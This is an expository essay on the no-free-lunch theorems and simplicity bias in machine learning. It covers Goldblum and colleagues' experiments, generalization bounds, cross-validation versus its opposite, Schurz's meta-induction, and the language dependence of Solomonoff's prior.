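$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

*K*ₚ is a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which each program also encodes its own length. For a network of 10,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the second term is 19 percentage points at 99% confidence. On the tables Goldblum and colleagues used, the guaranteed error was close to the measured error, so they conclude that simplicity explains almost all of the networks' success.

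The guarantee holds for any source of data, but it is only useful if some compressible network fits the training examples, and none would fit random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn make this point about all such results. The experiment was needed to show that a compressible network did fit these particular tables.

Next, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences. They generated the sequences from formulas that combine addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position *i* in the sequence. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the sequence's complexity. Under a uniform prior, the probability would not have changed with complexity. The largest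 version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the much smaller versions did.

GPT-3's training text presumably included many simple number sequences. To separate the effect of training from that of design, Goldblum and colleagues had the older GPT-2, with random parameters and no training, generate a million sequences of ten binary symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Simple sequences again came up exponentially more often. The untrained networks could also continue simple sequences better than chance. Their accuracy still averages exactly one half over all 1,024 possible sequences, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

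With sequences of 100 symbols, the effect of design alone almost disappears. Uniformly random sequences had an average complexity of 98.36, and sequences from untrained GPT-2 models averaged 98.00. With 100,000 sequences of each kind, the difference is statistically very clear, but it is tiny. It would arise if one in 270 of the untrained models' sequences were a single repeated symbol and the rest were as complex as random ones. Sequences from trained GPT-2 models averaged between 46 and 61, depending on the model's size. So in this test, nearly all of the preference for simple sequences came from training on human text.

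In their last experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one learner can work for both small and large datasets. They trained GoogLeNet, a fairly small image network, and ViT, a larger and more flexible one, then mixed their outputs. They penalized the weight given to ViT, so the mixture relied on GoogLeNet unless ViT fitted the data clearly better. They repeated this with Swin, another large network. The table gives the percentage of test images each system classified correctly.

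| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet (the largest dataset) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Swin | 74.7 | 64.2 | 83.6 |
| GoogLeNet + ViT | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| GoogLeNet + Swin | 93.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |

The mixtures do about as well as the better of their two parts, except that adding ViT lowers the score by three points on CIFAR-100. This is a fairly modest result, since people designed all three networks for images and all three datasets consist of images. In a similar experiment, a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on its higher powers did well with both few and many data points. But Goldblum and colleagues set the penalty ten times lower for the most complicated of their three target curves, so a person was still adjusting the learner to the problem.

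### Choosing among 100 million models

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that an expert must look at each problem and pick a suitable learner. Goldblum and colleagues reply that a computer could try a huge number of models and keep the one with the lowest error on a *validation set*, a set of examples held back from training. But with so many candidates, one might do well on the validation set by luck.

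The chance of this is easy to limit. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that a single model's error on *n* validation examples is more than ε below its true error with probability at most e^(−2nε²). With *N* candidates, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most *N* times as large. Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

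For 100 million candidates, 20,000 validation examples and 99% confidence, this is √((18.42 + 4.61)/(2 × 20,000)), or 2.4%. Goldblum and colleagues write that the gap is less than 3.4%, although they print the same formula. Leaving out the 2 in the denominator gives 3.4%, so they probably forgot it in the calculation. Their statement is still true, and the correct figure slightly strengthens their case.

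The number of candidates matters so little because the gap depends on its logarithm. With 10¹⁶ candidates instead of 10⁸, the gap grows only to 3.2%. The validation set might also overestimate the chosen model's performance and underestimate the best candidate's, so the chosen model could be worse than the best one by at most 4.9 percentage points.

Goldblum and colleagues extend the argument to all models that fit into a very short program. They mention a near state-of-the-art image model written in only 280 characters of code, and suggest that tens of thousands of examples are enough to choose among all programs of that length. That estimate is much too optimistic under the same formula. At 8 bits per character there are 2²²⁴⁰ such programs, and with 20,000 examples the gap could be 20%. Getting it back to 2.4% would take about 1.35 million examples.

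The bound also doesn't guarantee that any of the candidates is good. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that a small set of candidates protects against overfitting, which means doing much worse on new data than on the data used for fitting, but not against underfitting, which means doing badly on both. If the labels were coin tosses, nearly all of the 100 million models would have a validation error of about 50%, and the bound would correctly predict a true error of about 50% for the winner. The bound also assumes that the validation examples come from the same source as the cases the model will later be used on. So Goldblum and colleagues have shown that automatic selection is reliable, but it can find a useful model only if some candidate suits the problem.

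### Later work on simplicity bias

Goldblum and colleagues observed a simplicity bias but didn't vary it to test whether it made networks successful. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their networks learned rules that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested them on the other 64. They weakened a network's simplicity bias by drawing its starting parameters from a wider range. The network with the weaker bias did much worse on simple rules, and both networks did poorly on very complex ones.

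A strong bias toward simple rules can still be too weak to offset the greater number of complex ones. The number of possible rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the more biased network, the probability of each rule roughly halves with each bit, so the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. In the less biased network, the simplest rules were still some 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but complex rules were so numerous that the network nearly always started with one. Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels for the digits, which makes the target more complex, the more biased network's advantage shrank.

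In their first experiment, Goldblum and colleagues measure complexity with a file-compression method, because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity itself. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that any predictor a computer can run corresponds to some computable measure of description length, so the limit is not only practical. A network is therefore biased towards what is short by one particular measure, which may or may not suit the problem. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes another measure, the effective degree of a polynomial fitted to the network. The effective degree predicts performance on new data better than sharpness, a popular alternative, and training networks to keep it low improved their results on images, text and reinforcement learning.

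Simplicity isn't always an advantage, even on real data. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered this bias by changing the *activation function*, the small formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and it pushes networks towards simple solutions. Teney and colleagues searched by computer for the activation function that gave the best results on each dataset.

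For image classification, the search found almost no improvement, and when it started from ReLU it arrived at a function close to a widely used variant. On 16 tables of data, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap by letting the networks learn more abrupt and complex patterns. On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, using one new function for all of them raised average accuracy from 20% to 62%. Teney and colleagues used small, basic networks, so larger modern ones may already avoid some of these problems.

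Teney and colleagues accept Goldblum's argument that the simplicity bias works very well on average, but their results on tabular data qualify his. An image network can do well on tables it wasn't designed for, but a learner with a different bias can do better. Teney and colleagues don't think ReLU suits images so well by accident, because researchers spent years adjusting networks until they worked on images.

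How strongly a network prefers simple solutions also depends on how much data it has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest total description of the labels, counting both the rule and the bits needed for labels that the rule predicts badly. If one rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than another but saves 0.2 bits per example, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 10,000 examples.

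They tested this by training networks to tell small digits from large ones in pictures. The colour of a digit gave a simple but unreliable clue, its shape a more complex and reliable one, and a watermark a very complex clue that worked only in familiar settings. In one set of tests, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to shape as data increased. In another, they began with shape and switched to the watermark. The amount of data at which they switched closely matched the prediction, with a correlation of 0.976. The bias towards simplicity therefore hurt the networks in the first set of tests by favouring colour, but helped them in the second by delaying the switch to the watermark.

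### From these datasets to other problems

Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that the datasets they examined are far from random, and later work supports their claim that networks benefit from a simplicity bias on many of them. They also want to conclude that shared structure removes the limits set by the no-free-lunch theorems, but low complexity alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

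Data can have a short description that no practical learner can find. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a small secret number into a long string of bits. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity, but as far as anyone knows, no efficient method can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure of what a learner with limited computing power can get from data, and they propose measuring the structure that such a learner can extract. Two of them, Marc Finzi and Andrew Gordon Wilson, had also worked on Goldblum's paper. There, Goldblum and colleagues had already conceded that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can't carry out many short algorithms, because they spend a limited amount of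 computation on each input.

Low complexity also leaves learners a lot of room to disagree. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. It is known to send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two functions that fit are *x*, which sends 0 to 0, and *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9, which sends 0 to 9. Both have short formulas, and each belongs to some family of just 361 functions. Most people would choose the first, as would a learner that prefers short formulas, but the theory behind using small families doesn't determine which small family to use.

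Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn think that many recent explanations of deep learning confuse the simplicity of a class of models with the simplicity of an individual model. Classical learning theory proves that if a learner chooses from a sufficiently simple class of models, its error on the training data is a good guide to its error on new data. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model. Preferring simple models is therefore a substantial assumption about the problem, and calling it Occam's razor makes it sound better supported than it is.

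They consider possible justifications for the assumption. One is that the world is simple, but they find this hard to believe in such a general form. Another is that the *datasets* are simple, partly because of how people collect and organise them. For example, a photograph gets into CIFAR-10 because it shows one of ten familiar kinds of object, with a label that a person can recognise. Nobody publishes a benchmark of lottery draws or encrypted messages, because no learner would make progress on it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn add that this can't be the full explanation, since people do little to organise internet text before models learn from it.

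This selection weakens the claim that real problems in general are simple. It matters less to someone who only wants a learner for the sort of tasks that people collect, because the selected datasets are then roughly the right sample. In effect, Goldblum and colleagues replaced the uniform weights on tasks with those implied by public data collections, and found that one type of learner does well across much of that distribution. This is a real kind of generality, but it is relative to those collections.

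The experiments can't show what happens on new kinds of tasks. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their observations may not hold for all datasets, and that nobody can mathematically prove facts about the distribution of real data. A hospital with readings from a new type of sensor can test whether a standard network works on them. Before the test, its main reason for optimism is that such networks have worked on many other kinds of data. Hume questioned this kind of inference from past cases to a new one.

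## Cross-validation, its opposite, and whether experience can justify a bias

A hospital choosing a learner for its new sensor data would normally use *cross-validation*. It splits the data into parts, trains each candidate learner on all parts but one, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until every part has been tested on, then keeps the learner with the lowest average error. The simplest version uses a single validation set, with only one split. Wolpert uses a story about two scientists to ask what justifies this procedure.

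Both scientists have the same list of favourite learners. The first uses cross-validation to pick the learner with the lowest error, retrains it on all the data and uses it to make new predictions. The second does the same but picks the learner with the highest error, which Wolpert calls anti-cross-validation. Since the list never changes, each scientist follows a fixed procedure that turns data into predictions, and so is also a learner. The theorem therefore applies to them too, and they tie when every problem counts equally.

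Wolpert admits that it is difficult to produce problems on which the second scientist wins, but it isn't too hard with the eight kinds of oatmeal. Suppose the list contains a majority learner, which predicts that every untried bowl will have whichever label was more common in the data, and an anti-majority learner, which predicts the opposite. Suppose also that temperature decides everything, so that either the cold bowls are all tasty and the hot ones all bad, or the reverse. The eater has tried only the four cold kinds. Their labels all agree, so in cross-validation the majority learner makes no mistakes and the anti-majority learner gets everything wrong. The first scientist therefore picks the majority learner and is wrong about all four hot kinds, while the second picks the anti-majority learner and is right about all four.

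These two learners come from *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021). If we ignore ties, the two scientists always pick different learners and so make opposite predictions. Their errors add up to 1 in every possible world, so cross-validation does worse than a coin toss whenever anti-cross-validation does better.

### Why nobody accepts the second scientist

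Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation. He sees testing on held-out data as a formal version of the scientific method, in which researchers choose between theories by how well they predict experiments done after the theories were formulated. Since a learner's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems, preferring cross-validation means assuming that some distributions are more likely than others, but nobody has managed to specify which ones. Researchers often argue about whether to prefer smooth functions or models with few parameters, but Wolpert says nobody debates the assumption behind cross-validation, even though every contest with a hidden test set relies on it.

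The same assumption lies behind trust in track records. Wolpert imagines that Professor Smith's search algorithms have outperformed Professor Jones's on most problems so far. Averaged over all possible universes, predicting that Smith will stay ahead is no more accurate than predicting that Jones will suddenly take over. This holds even if Jones's algorithm just searches at random. (Wolpert declines to consider the implications for tenure decisions and grants.)

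Uniform weights also require people to ignore very strong evidence. Suppose there are a billion possible kinds of bowl, and a labelling rule fixed in advance correctly labels 900 of 1,000 chosen at random. Under uniform weights, the chance of its scoring 900 or more was below one in 10¹⁵⁹, and its expected error on the untried kinds is still 50%. Anyone who keeps the uniform weights has to regard the score as a fluke, and almost everyone would give up the weights instead.

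### Learning which problems to expect

A natural defence of cross-validation is that it has worked on many datasets, and that real problems have so far shared structure, as Goldblum and colleagues found. However, Ebtekar and colleagues point out that inferring the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies again.

Suppose there are *N* problems in a row, each a function from *n* inputs to *k* possible labels, and a learner has seen the first *m* functions in full. The remaining problems can then continue in

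$$k^{(N-m)n}\ \text{ways, of which exactly}\ k^{(N-m-1)n}$$

have any given function next. The proof gives every possible function a number and treats that number as the label of the problem. This turns a sequence of problems into one large labelling, and the original counting argument does the rest.

For example, suppose ten people each like or dislike each of the eight kinds of oatmeal. Nine have revealed all their verdicts, and all nine dislike reeking bowls and like the rest. The tenth person could still have any of the 256 possible sets of verdicts, and counting them gives no reason to expect the set the other nine share. This example gives the learner more information than it would have in practice, where nobody sees all the answers to past problems.

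The earlier objection to uniform weights applies here too, but a weaker conclusion doesn't depend on them. Experience can strengthen or correct a bias, but it can't supply the first one, because a learner needs some bias before it can draw any conclusion from experience.

Our microbial ancestors presumably knew very little, yet their descendants learn well. Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test whether this makes evolution an exception. Each creature is born with a fixed function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. The population is infinite, so it has enough variety without mutation.

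The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the creatures are drawn uniformly from all possible functions, one in 19 survives each day, so one in 6,859 is left after three days. All the survivors are right about 4, 8 and 11, but when a new number comes on the fourth day, again only one in 19 survives. Selection has removed the creatures that were wrong about the first three numbers without making the rest any better at new ones.

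A small initial bias would change this. Suppose that 1% of the original creatures copy the number they receive, while the rest are uniform as before. Copiers then make up about 98.6% of the survivors after three days, and 98.7% of those survivors live through the fourth day. Even if only one creature in a million were a copier, copiers would make up about 98% of the survivors after six days.

But suppose the favoured 1% instead compute *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9, the formula from the previous section that also gives the right answers for 4, 8 and 11. They take over just as quickly, then all die on the first new number. Under these rules, nothing in the first three days distinguishes the useful bias from the fatal one. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution didn't start from a uniform population, because molecules can form simple computing machines and so make some functions much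 more common than others. If so, evolution had a helpful bias from the start.

### Justifying a learner relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the comparison between the two scientists leaves out an important part of how many learners work. The theorem treats every learner as *data-only*, meaning that it takes in only data. They argue that many standard learners are instead *model-dependent*, meaning that the user must also supply a *model*, which here is a set of candidate rules or learners. Cross-validation, for example, can't start until someone provides a list of learners. So we can ask how well a method uses the list it receives, whatever the list contains.

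By that standard the two scientists are very different. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider a simple version that trains *L* learners on the first half of *n* examples and compares them on the second half. They show that

$$\text{expected error of the chosen rule}\;\le\;\text{expected error of the best learner}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln L}{n}}$$

where "best" means best after training on half the data. With 100 learners and 10,000 examples, the last term is 2.1 percentage points. If the best learner has an error of 5% and the worst 60%, the first scientist ends up with at most 7.1%. The same argument in reverse shows that the second ends up with at least 57.9%.

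This holds for every possible labelling, yet the two scientists tie on average. They tie because, under uniform weights, all the learners on the list are wrong about half the time on nearly every problem. The first scientist's choice is close to the best learner and the second's is close to the worst, but both have error rates near 50%. With these numbers, anti-cross-validation can win only if the best and worst learners are within 4.3 percentage points of each other, in which case the choice hardly matters.

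The bound covers errors on all inputs, whereas Wolpert counts only errors on unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the two measures are often almost the same. If inputs have 40 yes-or-no features, every combination is equally likely, and there are fewer than a million examples, the two measures differ by less than one in a million on average.

Like the earlier bound for 100 million models, this one requires the examples to come independently from the same source, so it doesn't help the eater who tried only cold bowls. A hospital that trains a system on patients from one ward and uses it in another could have the same problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that cross-validation therefore assumes the evidence so far isn't misleading. They see this assumption as part of stating the learning problem, but a user still has to check whether it is true.

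The user also needs a reason to believe that the model contains something good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accuses Hume of a logical slip. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as every journey has a destination but not all journeys have the same one. If Sober is right, nobody has to defend a general principle that nature is uniform. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) discusses an example from the philosopher John Norton. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride, and a specific principle about crystals supported her inference.

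That principle needed evidence too, and the evidence involved further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this could go on forever. They claim only that machine learning adds no new difficulty, since the chain of assumptions soon leads out of machine learning and back to Hume's original problem. This seems right, but it means that their answer explains why cross-validation is better than its opposite without explaining why any particular model should work.

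Choosing a model also involves a trade-off. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that simpler models are better in one respect, because they come with stronger guarantees. But a small set of candidate rules may contain no good ones. If the model contains only one rule, the learner is certain to pick the best rule available, however bad it is. Sterkenburg concludes that what we already know about the problem limits how far we should simplify.

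Neural networks fit this account less well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that a typical network can represent almost any continuous function, so the declared model rules out very little. Many settings of the network's parameters fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure tends to find particular kinds of these settings. Much of the bias therefore comes from the procedure, and the user hasn't stated it. This gap is serious because today's most general systems use neural networks.

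For learners that do fit the account, it distinguishes two things people may mean by a general method: one that can be applied anywhere, and one that performs well everywhere. Cross-validation is general in the first sense, because anyone can apply it to any list of learners in any field, and its guarantee holds whenever its conditions are met. It doesn't perform well everywhere, since a list of useless learners gives useless results, but its justification doesn't require that. A hospital can have good reason to use cross-validation with learners suited to sensor data, even though the same procedure and learners would fail on most logically possible problems.

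### Following whichever method has done best

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, regards the no-free-lunch theorem as a radical version of Hume's scepticism. His answer is *meta-induction*, which applies induction to methods of prediction instead of directly to events. Suppose several forecasters predict each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. A meta-inductivist makes a forecast using their forecasts and a record of how well each forecaster has done. The forecasters can use any method, so if a fortune-teller has the best record, the meta-inductivist will follow the fortune-teller.

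The simplest strategy is to copy whoever has the best record so far, but this can fail badly. Suppose one forecaster always says "tasty", the other always says "bad", and the meta-inductivist copies the first when their records are tied. If the bowls alternate, starting with a bad one, the meta-inductivist is wrong every day, while each forecaster is right half the time. Schurz therefore favours an average of the forecasts that gives more weight to forecasters who have outperformed the meta-inductivist.

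This strategy has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events, provided the scoring method meets a mild mathematical condition. As Bakshi explains, after *n* rounds the average score is at most √(*m*/*n*) below that of the best forecaster, where *m* depends on the number of forecasters. A hundred times as many rounds shrinks the maximum gap to a tenth, and in the long run it disappears. Schurz then argues that a meta-inductivist should follow ordinary inductive methods because they have the best record so far. He says this isn't circular, because the guarantee is purely mathematical and doesn't rely on past success.

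The guarantee is compatible with the tie because two methods can have the same average even if one can lose to the other by more than it can win. In the table of three breakfasts, for example, "same as yesterday" makes two fewer mistakes than "always tasty" in the history NNN and one fewer in TNN. "Always tasty" makes one fewer in each of TNT, NTT and NTN. The totals are equal, but "same as yesterday" sometimes wins by two and never loses by more than one. Wolpert calls such differences head-to-head distinctions and says results like Schurz's are of this kind.

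They disagree about whether these distinctions are a reason to choose a method. In his 2020 paper, Wolpert speculated that the distinctions might one day explain why cross-validation is better than its opposite. A year later, he replied that the distinctions give no reason to prefer one method under the usual forms of Bayesian decision theory, in which people should maximise their expected score. He also doubts that the guarantee is very relevant to real science, where researchers consider only a few theories at a time and don't switch after every observation.

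Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that the expected scores are equal only because of the uniform weights. If every endless sequence of tasty and bad bowls counts equally, the sequences in which meta-induction does better than inferior methods in the long run have a total probability of zero. There are still infinitely many of them, and Schurz argues that they are the only worlds in which intelligent prediction can succeed. He concedes that meta-induction has a small short-run loss, but considers this acceptable because the method does well in regular worlds and avoids large losses in others. This is a reasonable policy for someone who can't settle on a prior, but Wolpert is right that, according to decision theory, someone who has a prior should maximise their expected score under it.

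Wolpert and Schurz also discuss a prior that gives the same weight to every *number* of tasty breakfasts out of ten, from 0 to 10, instead of to every *pattern*. After nine tasty breakfasts, the chance that the tenth is tasty would then be 10/11 instead of 1/2. Wolpert attributes this prior to Schurz and objects that thousands of experiments in statistical physics support equal weights on patterns. Schurz answers that he never favoured it, and that it describes what someone believes before having any evidence, whereas the physicists' weights describe how physical systems behave. His second point seems correct, because equal weights on patterns can work for the atoms in a magnet without being a sensible starting point for every other question.

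Wolpert's other objection uses the two scientists again. For any meta-inductive method there is an opposite method, and there are priors under which the opposite succeeds and the original fails. He concludes that no meta-inductive method is guaranteed to succeed whenever any method does. Schurz accepts the mathematics but replies that his guarantee covers only *accessible* methods, whose forecasts and records the meta-inductivist can see. If anti-cross-validation is one of these methods and keeps outperforming the others, the meta-inductivist will eventually follow it.

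This reply works, but it depends heavily on the pool, since the enlarged method also has an opposite outside the pool. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves a related limit without using uniform weights. The proof covers any method for predicting an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, where a method succeeds if it predicts every digit correctly from some point on. The sequences on which a method succeeds can be put in a numbered list, but those on which it fails are too numerous for any such list. This is also true of meta-induction, whichever methods are in its pool.

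Bakshi raises a different objection, which concerns Schurz's second step. At any time, some methods have exactly the same record as ordinary induction but will make different predictions later. For instance, the copying rule and the cubic formula from the evolution example both have perfect records after 4, 8 and 11, so a meta-inductivist with both in the pool has no basis for trusting one more than the other. Bakshi also notes that Curie's inference about radium chloride had no record of success that could have singled it out. Track records are therefore only part of what makes an inference reasonable, and some preference between methods has to come from elsewhere.

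If Schurz's guarantee holds, a system can become more general by drawing on others. Suppose the pool contains the chess engine and the all-rounder from the first section, and a meta-inductivist keeps separate records for chess, translation and rain. With enough feedback on each task, its scores should approach 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Weighting the tasks equally gives a generality score of 0.80, compared with 0.33 for the engine and 0.63 for the all-rounder. The meta-inductivist would still fail at any task that neither of them can do. Ebtekar and colleagues adopt Schurz's idea of accessible methods but compare the learner with every computer program, which requires deciding how much weight to give each program.

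## Solomonoff's prior and the choice of programming language

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, proposed a weight for every possible program. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The weights add up to at most one if no program is the beginning of a longer one.

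The probability of some data *x* is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the computer that runs the programs or, equivalently, the programming language. *Solomonoff induction* predicts the next symbol by comparing the probabilities of the possible continuations. After a thousand tasty bowls of oatmeal, it gives a high probability to the next one being tasty too, because a program that prints "tasty" forever is very short, while one that switches to "bad" after exactly a thousand bowls also has to contain the number 1,000.

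If these weights are the right ones, nobody has to draw up a list of tasks before calling a system general. Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of "universal intelligence", for example, is a generality score like *G* that gives weights of this kind to all computable environments. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff induction as proof that general learning is possible in any world that has any kind of structure.

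### A free lunch from a new prior

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, replace the uniform weights in the no-free-lunch theorem with Solomonoff's. They prove that some learner then has an expected error below 1/2 on unseen inputs. If all the labels it has seen are "tasty", this learner predicts "tasty" for the rest. It beats chance because the rule "everything is tasty" has a very short program, so the rule's weight stays above a fixed minimum however many inputs there are. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the learner may need to see nearly all the inputs and may beat chance by very little.

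A more useful result applies to a learner that returns the simplest rule consistent with its examples. Suppose the true rule takes *K* bits to describe, and the learner sees the labels of a small, randomly chosen share θ of *n* inputs. Its error rate on the unlabelled inputs is then at most about 2*K*/(*n*θ). With a million inputs, 10% of them labelled, and a rule of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 2%.

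The examples do have to be well spread. Lattimore and Hutter describe 16 inputs, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, each labeled with its first digit. A learner that is given only the first eight inputs sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is that every label is 0, which is wrong for all eight remaining inputs.

Wolpert cites Lattimore and Hutter's paper as an example of work that simply assumes a particular prior and then shows that some learners do better under it, which the no-free-lunch theorems never ruled out. Lattimore and Hutter admit that favouring simple problems is a bias, but they call it a universal one because it favours no style of structured problem over another. Wolpert is right about the logic, so the question is whether Solomonoff's prior is better justified than its rivals.

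### The mixture bound

One argument for Solomonoff's prior is a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of data. The guarantee is stated in terms of *log loss*, which penalizes a forecast by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. The penalty is one bit for a forecast of 1/2, and 0.15 bits for a forecast of 0.9 that comes true. The probability a predictor gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gave to each outcome in turn, so its total penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the sequence.

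Suppose there is a list of predictors, where predictor *i* gives the sequence *x* a probability of νᵢ(*x*) and has a weight of *w*ᵢ. The *mixture* gives *x* the weighted average of these probabilities. None of the terms in the average is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(x)\;\ge\;w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality:

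$$\text{loss of the mixture}\;\le\;\text{loss of predictor } i+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

For example, suppose one forecaster says every morning that the bowl has a 90% chance of being tasty, another says 10%, and each has a weight of 1/2. After ten tasty bowls, the first forecaster has lost 1.52 bits and the second 33.2. The mixture has lost 2.52 bits, which is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit more than the first forecaster.

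If the predictors are programs with Solomonoff's weights, log₂(1/*w*ᵢ) is the length of the program in bits. The mixture therefore loses at most 1,000 bits more than a 1,000-bit program, however many forecasts it makes. Over a million forecasts, the extra loss averages at most a thousandth of a bit per forecast. By contrast, Schurz's guarantee for meta-induction allows the total gap to keep growing, although the average gap shrinks.

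This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the bound only compares the mixture with other predictors. If coin tosses determine the bowls, no program can predict them better than chance, and neither can the mixture. But the mixture can't do much worse than always forecasting 1/2, because that is itself a program.

The derivation works for any positive weights, so it isn't specific to Solomonoff's. Since the weights can't add up to more than one, at most 1,024 predictors can have a guaranteed gap of ten bits or less, and whoever chooses the weights decides which predictors those are.

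### Two functions on nineteen numbers

Short programs seem a natural choice. The earlier example from Ebtekar and colleagues, which uses the numbers 0 to 18 and arithmetic that wraps around at 19, shows why other ideas of simplicity don't settle the choice. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and they are split equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0.

The copying rule is *f*₁, and the cubic *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 is *f*₂. The cubic is the product of the differences between *x* and each of the three known inputs (4, 8 and 11), plus *x*. The product is zero at those inputs, so the two functions agree there. At 0 the product is −352, which wraps around to 9, so *f*₁ predicts 0 and *f*₂ predicts 9.

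The standard advice in classical learning theory is to choose from a small class of functions, since a large class contains a function that fits almost any data. There are 130,321 functions of the form *ax*³ + *bx*² + *cx* + *d*, and for any three observations, 19 of them fit, so a good fit is little evidence that a function is the right one. The class of straight lines, *ax* + *b*, has only 361 members and includes *f*₁, but the class *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b* is the same size and includes *f*₂.

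The data can't separate the two classes. Fitting a straight line to the first two observations gives *f*₁, which correctly predicts the third, that 11 goes to 11. Fitting the other class to the same two observations gives *a* = −6 and *b* = 9, which is *f*₂, and this also predicts the third correctly. Any guarantee based on size is the same for both classes.

The same trick works for any class, because adding one fixed function to every member changes what the class contains but not how many members it has. Ebtekar and colleagues show that subtler measures have the same problem, including the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg defends the VC dimension as a robust measure of how simple a class is, but a learner can't use it to choose between two equally simple classes.

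Ebtekar and colleagues picked *x*³ − 4*x*² for the second class after seeing the observations, whereas the usual guarantees require choosing the class beforehand. But if someone had chosen this class beforehand, it would have had the same guarantee as the straight lines, and the theory gives no reason to avoid it. A preference for low powers of *x* is also unreliable in general. The function that equals 0 at the integers from 0 to 9 and 10 at the integers from 10 to 18 is easy to describe, but any polynomial that matches it must have a degree of at least ten, because it is zero at ten points and not zero everywhere.

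Program length does decide between *f*₁ and *f*₂. In any ordinary language, "return *x*" is shorter than the cubic formula. If the difference is 20 bits, *f*₁ gets about a million times the weight of *f*₂. But someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the cubic and returning *x* takes a long formula. In that language *f*₂ is the simpler function, so Solomonoff induction predicts 9.

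### How much depends on the language

The standard defence is that the choice of language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter. If the interpreter takes 2,000 bits, the shortest program for any data grows by at most 2,000 bits. That hardly matters for a file of ten million bits, but the three observations above contain only about 13 bits of information. Lattimore and Hutter put the constants in their bound at around 100 to 500 for a natural programming language. A difference of 100 bits changes a program's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

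In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg points out that the order in which we choose the languages and the data matters. If we fix two languages and then let the data grow, the difference per symbol between the complexities they assign disappears. But if we fix the data first, we can find two languages that assign it complexities as far apart as we like. The second case applies to real predictions, which are always about particular, finite data.

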